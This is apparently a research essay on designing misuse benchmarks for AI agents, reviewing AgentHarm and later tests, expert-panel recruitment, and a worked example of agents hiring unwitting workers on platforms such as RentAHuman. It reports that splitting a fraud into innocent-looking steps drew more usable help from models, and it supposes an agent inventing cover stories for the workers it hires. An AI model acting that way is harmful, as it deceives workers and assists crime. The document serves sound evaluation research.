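AI researchers wrote many of the tasks in current tests of agent misuse, and newer tests often reuse older tasks. For *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 tasks by hand because those written by language models were unrealistic. The writers came from the AI security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, and a second person reviewed each task. Each of the 11 categories has ten tasks, so copyright infringement counts as much as fraud in the overall score. The other categories are cybercrime, self-harm, harassment, sexual content, drugs, disinformation, hate, violence and terrorism.

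The test by Andriushchenko and colleagues leaves out physical actions, languages other than English, and requests that could have an innocent purpose. With those limits, it would miss the North Koreans who hold programming jobs under false names.

Later tests still rely on these choices. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of agents that government bodies from Singapore, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere published in January 2026. Of its 79 fraud tasks, 69 came from existing public collections, including 28 from AgentHarm. Kenya wrote the other ten, on frauds such as phishing and impersonation. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) also used AgentHarm's scenarios, adding follow-up messages and six other languages. In October 2026, every harmful task in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring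 Benchmark* (2026) came from two older collections, one of them built on AgentHarm. Reusing tasks saves work and lets researchers compare models over time, but it also carries over any gaps in the original tasks.

Other researchers cover one field or base their tests on the law. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) has 104 tasks, mostly about computer security. Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LJ-Bench*, took 76 types of crime from the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, wrote 144 tasks for agents that operate phones, based on six Chinese laws and regulations and 34 official sources describing real violations. Basing tests on the law gives a clear definition of misuse and adds offences that AI researchers might overlook, such as mass reporting of a business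 rival. But it limits the tests to acts that a legislature has already banned, and it brings in one country's politics. About 12% of the Chinese tasks concern "social polarization", which includes arguing against marriage and showing off wealth.

Mai and colleagues made the most thorough use of crime experts, although they tested text answers rather than agents. Police and policy officials reviewed the stages of each fraud, the choice of scenarios, the offender profiles, the prompts and the scoring rules, and then scored some answers themselves. This took so much expert time that the team could cover only three frauds.

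The experts might have used that time better by checking more frauds with one offender profile each, because changing the type of fraud changed the models' answers far more than changing the type of offender did. The team also left out fraud by abuse of position because it judged AI unlikely to help with it. That decision is worth reconsidering now that employees can give agents access to their employers' accounts.

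The institute (AISI) plans to extend its tests to consumer apps built on AI models, such as those that edit or generate content.

### Whom to ask for what

No single kind of expert has done well at every part of forecasting crime. The table shows whom to ask about each question a test designer needs to answer.

| Question | Whom to ask first | Case behind the choice |
|---|---|---|
| What crimes could people commit? | Former offenders and people who build attacks | Young and Yung designed file-locking extortion 17 years before it became a mass crime |
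| Would the crime pay, and what else would it require? | Fraud investigators, payment specialists and criminologists | Two scenario teams that started from technology left out ransomware |
| Who would be hurt? | Victim-support workers | Two workshops on AI crime had no category for fake sexual images |
| What can agents do now, and what will they do soon? | AI researchers | Specialists gave higher chances than trained forecasters to AI achievements that soon happened |
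| How likely is the crime by a given date? | Forecasters with tested records | The Good Judgment Project won its tournament with people it had picked on results |

The argument for consulting former offenders is weaker than it looks. Young and Yung were computer scientists, and the only direct comparison of hackers with police experts, Coutorie's, had 16 participants. The cases support asking people who have had to make an attack work, but whether those people also need to have broken the law is a matter of judgment.

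Investigators and victim-support workers see different cases of the same type of crime. Police and banks know about the cases people report to them, while helpline workers hear from people who are too ashamed or frightened to report anything.

Criminologists can contribute research on why people offend and how they work together. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) urges them to work with AI specialists to predict and contain the risks of agents. He is mainly concerned with agents that break the law through their interactions with one another, which is misuse only if a person intends it. He also says that five-year-old work may be hopelessly out of date in AI, while criminologists may still call ten-year-old work recent. A criminologist on a panel therefore needs an up-to-date account of what agents can do.

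AI researchers can supply that account, but organisers should ask them about future systems as well as current ones. OpenAI did not ask GPT-4's testers about future systems.

### Finding the right people

Researchers have studied how to get good answers from a panel of experts much more than how to choose its members. Mauksch, von der Gracht and Gordon (2020), in *Who is an expert for foresight?*, observe that psychologists who study decisions are suspicious of expertise, while people who run foresight projects often take it for granted. They think expert judgment is useful for exploring plausible futures, but that it's crucial to know how the recruitment method affects the result. Their press release, from the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, adds that it is often unclear what criteria organisers used to choose their experts.

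In *Die Expertenauswahl bei Delphi-Befragungen* (choosing experts for Delphi surveys), Häder advises organisers to decide on the survey's aim first and base the selection plan on it. Häder distinguishes four possible aims and describes how to find participants for each. For a misuse evaluation, this means recruiting separately for suggesting ideas and for estimating probabilities.

Tests are the best-supported way to choose people to estimate probabilities, since Hemming and colleagues found that experience and peer recommendations were poor guides. There is no equivalent test for people who think of new crimes. Asking candidates to list the crimes that followed an earlier technology would not work, because they would already know the answers. For ideas, it makes more sense to recruit a varied group and accept that some people will contribute nothing.

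### The Belgian Federal Police panel

The Belgian Federal Police ran a Delphi panel on future crime in 2006 and 2007. Loyens, Maesschalck and Bouckaert (2011), in *Delphi in Criminal Justice Policy*, who helped to run it, give an unusually frank account of the practical problems. They wanted each expert to meet six conditions:

- knowledge of a relevant field, such as policing, insurance, banking or computing
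- willingness to spend time on the project
- freedom to speak personally, not for an employer
- no direct stake in the outcome
- openness to changing their mind
- enough motivation to finish

They also wanted both creative and practical people. In two preparatory workshops, a few experts, mostly from the police, picked broad social trends such as migration, ageing and new technology. The outside experts then emailed lists of crimes that each trend might cause by 2011, with the likely place, target, tactics and offender for each crime.

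The police found it harder to keep experts involved than to find them. Of about 27 outside experts they contacted, 14 answered the first questionnaire, three answered the second and nine came to the final meeting. Only one met the first deadline. The police paid nobody, for ethical and budgetary reasons, and had started in the summer holidays. Public servants mostly felt a duty to take part, but academics had little to gain from anonymous work that wouldn't count as a publication. Contributions ranged from two lines to the work of whole teams.

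Loyens and colleagues conclude that a panel needs good experts, a reason for them to stay, clear instructions and a sensible timetable. Their study can't show that following this advice makes forecasts more accurate. The forecasts ran to 2011, the year the article appeared, but Loyens and colleagues chose to discuss the method, not the forecasts. The organisers were satisfied, although they found the individual ideas "not always that innovative". That may be partly because the trends were chosen beforehand, which steered 14 outsiders towards subjects that five people had picked. Loyens and colleagues thought that choosing them beforehand also made the discussion deeper.

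### Objections and difficulties

**Former offenders** may boast, lie or describe methods that no longer work, and the ones police caught may be less skilled than the rest. These problems matter less when they only suggest crimes, because other panellists can reject a bad idea. A false probability is harder to spot, so it's better not to rely on former offenders for probability estimates. They also shouldn't see the finished tests or the other groups' answers.

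Paying every panellist the same fixed fee avoids rewarding anyone for inventing frightening crimes. Organisers shouldn't pay people to recount their own offences, because those people would then profit twice from their victims. If an organisation can't accept paying offenders at all, security engineers with clean records are the obvious substitute.

Secrecy affects both what experts will say and what organisers can publish. Lentini's experts would discuss some break-ins only in private, so anonymity is useful even though it puts academics off. Mai and colleagues give their prompts only to verified researchers, and Andriushchenko and colleagues hold back 30% of their tasks so that developers can't train models on them. Both precautions are sensible, but nobody can check a secret forecast, so organisers should give a dated copy to an outside body that can open it when the forecast falls due.

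A well-researched list of new crimes would also be useful to criminals. Panellists can describe the victim, the gain and the kind of help an agent would give, and leave out the method. For example, "Fraudsters will use agents to hire couriers who don't know that the goods are stolen" is specific enough to be proved wrong without explaining how to commit the crime. Only the small team that builds the test needs more detail.

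For some crimes, the test itself could be illegal. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, new British legislation will let authorised organisations check, under strict conditions, whether a model can make such material.

**Interested parties** include almost every useful expert, so the Belgian condition that experts have no stake in the outcome would, taken literally, leave few people to ask. Security companies sell protection, police forces want larger budgets, charities need donations, and developers may prefer tests that their models pass. It is more practical to publish each panellist's interests and calculate the results with and without each group. Readers could then see, for example, whether removing the security companies moves a crime from second place to twentieth.

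A panel drawn from one country will miss crimes that depend on other countries' banks, apps and customs. Kenya's ten tasks are a modest start. Separate national panels could each work in their own language and send their lists of crimes to a common organiser. Translating an English list would cost less but would add no new crimes.

### An example: the agent that hires people

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an AI agent that plans a crime and hires people through online labour platforms to do parts of it. Each task looks like an ordinary errand to the worker. English law calls people who unknowingly carry out someone else's crime innocent agents. In one old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife. Krook concludes that workers hired by an AI agent would also be innocent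 if they knew nothing, though perhaps not if they suspected a crime and chose not to ask.

Krook also discusses agents that commit crimes without being instructed to. Those cases would need a different kind of test, because nobody has misused the agent.

Krook relies mostly on hypothetical cases, but agents can already hire people. On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 public adverts on RentAHuman, a site built for agents to hire people, for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Software had posted 99 of them, though a person may have been directing it. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 adverts for abuses such as account fraud and impersonation, and only one was flagged wrongly. This shows that people try to buy dubious help there, but not that the crimes succeeded. The adverts offered 12,049 places, and workers appear to have filled only 295.

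The following procedure shows how a panel could turn this possibility into a test. The group sizes, ratings and forecast questions are invented.

#### Listing and merging the crimes

The organisers want four groups of six people: attack-builders and former offenders, fraud and platform specialists, victim-support workers, and AI researchers. The organisers invite 12 people for each group because about half of the outside experts answered the Belgian police's first questionnaire. They pay everyone and avoid August.

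Each person privately writes down crimes in which an AI agent hires somebody who doesn't know the purpose. The organisers give no examples until every list is in. This step has some support from experiments on brainstorming, which have repeatedly found that people produce more ideas when they work alone and then pool the results. Choosing whom to invite is a matter of judgment.

A fraud specialist would probably point out that the basic crime is old. For years, criminals have advertised work-from-home jobs in which people unknowingly forward goods bought with stolen cards. An agent might contribute only the ability to recruit and manage hundreds of these workers cheaply. A victim-support worker might add that the workers are victims too, since police may question them and banks may close their accounts.

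Two people then independently sort the ideas into distinct crimes, keeping any that only one panellist suggested. They can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Mehta and Deshkumar separately judged which of 303 adverts were relevant to security, and reported a kappa of 0.86. They disagreed about 24, so *p*ₒ was 0.92. With two possible answers and so few disagreements, *p*ₑ can't be much below 0.5, which limits kappa to about 0.84. Only about 51 adverts were relevant, which raises *p*ₑ further, so the true kappa was probably nearer 0.75. That is still good agreement, but the example shows why organisers should publish the raw counts.

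#### Rating by separate groups

Each group rates the merged list without seeing the others' ratings. For harm, the organisers ask for two numbers, the damage to one victim and the total number of victims across all offenders, to avoid repeating the UCL workshop's mistake about stalking. The table shows overall ratings of concern out of ten.

| Crime with unwitting workers | Attack-builders | Fraud and platform staff | Victim support | AI researchers | Average |
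|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding goods bought with stolen cards | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Doing separate parts of a burglary | 8 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6.0 |
| Helping a stalker to find someone | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 5.5 |

If there were money for only two tests, choosing by the averages would leave out stalking, even though the people who know its victims rated it the most serious. The organisers therefore guarantee a test for each group's first choice, then use the averages to fill any remaining places. Coutorie's panels and the missing sexual images are reasons to keep the groups separate, but nobody has shown that choosing tests this way identifies more of the crimes that later occur.

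#### Seed questions and dated probabilities

Ten trained forecasters join the panel at this point. They and the specialists first answer about 15 seed questions, such as how many adverts RentAHuman will list on a given day next month, what share of them will have been posted by software, and what the median pay will be. The published figures for February 2026 are useful background, but they can't be used for seed questions because panellists may have read them. Other seed questions could be about how well a new agent will score on a benchmark its developer hasn't run yet.

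The organisers then ask about the crime itself:

- What is the probability that, by 31 December 2028, a court will convict someone of using an AI agent to hire a worker who unknowingly did part of a crime?
- What is the probability that a police force or labour platform will publish a confirmed case by that date?
- In a sample of 300 adverts from February 2028, how many will the same seven rules flag?

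Courts are slow, so the second question may be settled years before the first. The organisers also ask for both probabilities twice, once assuming that the main platforms start checking who is behind each advert and once assuming that they don't. If the platforms act and the crime never appears, the panel will already have estimated how much difference the checks would make.

Panellists see one another's reasons and answer again. The organisers combine the answers to the advert question using weights from the seed questions. Most of the evidence for weighting comes from estimates of quantities in other fields, so the organisers also publish the unweighted result. They use a simple average for the yes-or-no questions and include them in a larger set covering many crimes so that someone can score the panel.

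#### A harmless test

The test takes place on an offline imitation of a labour platform. Software simulates the workers, and all the names, addresses and payments are fictitious. The agent receives a criminal's instructions and, in a separate run, an honest job of similar difficulty, such as organising deliveries for a charity. Comparing the two runs shows whether an agent that fails at the crime is refusing or is incompetent. AgentHarm also has honest counterparts for its tasks.

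The testers record whether the agent refuses, whether it finishes the job, and what it tells a worker who asks what the errand is for. An agent that invents an innocent explanation helps keep the worker ignorant, which the crime depends on. The testers would miss this if they judged each errand separately. In the fraud tests by Mai and colleagues, models' answers scored an average of 0.86 points higher for usability on the six-point scale when the team presented the steps of a crime as innocent requests.

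The testers also have to watch what the agent does, not just ask it whether the request is harmful. Sun and colleagues found that one model recognised about 69% of misuse instructions when asked to judge them, but carried out almost all of them when told to act. They ran some tests on real phones, where agents placed and paid for real orders. This was more realistic than using an imitation platform, but a test with real workers would expose those workers to the deception being studied.

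A simulation can't show whether real workers would become suspicious. Fraud specialists can write the simulated workers' replies based on past cases, but those replies still depend on the specialists' judgment. To estimate how much the agent helps, the testers also need people to attempt the same task on the imitation platform without an agent.

#### Checking against what happened

The organisers set the review dates before the panel starts, perhaps every six months, and appoint someone outside the project as reviewer. At each review, the reviewer lists new cases from courts, police, platforms and victims' organisations before looking at the panel's forecasts. Without the shared categories that Maras calls for, the reviewer has to write down a set in advance and keep to it.

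Repeating the count of adverts is easier, but it can't reliably detect small changes. With about 300 adverts in each sample, the flagged share would have to move about six percentage points from the original 17% before chance became an unlikely explanation. Because one person can post many similar adverts, the change would need to be larger still. The reviewer should also count adverts on ordinary labour platforms, since offenders may prefer a larger site that wasn't built for AI agents.

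When the reviewer finds a crime that the panel missed, the organisers add a test for it and ask who would have known about it. For example, if the first reports came from a delivery workers' union, the next panel should include somebody from it.
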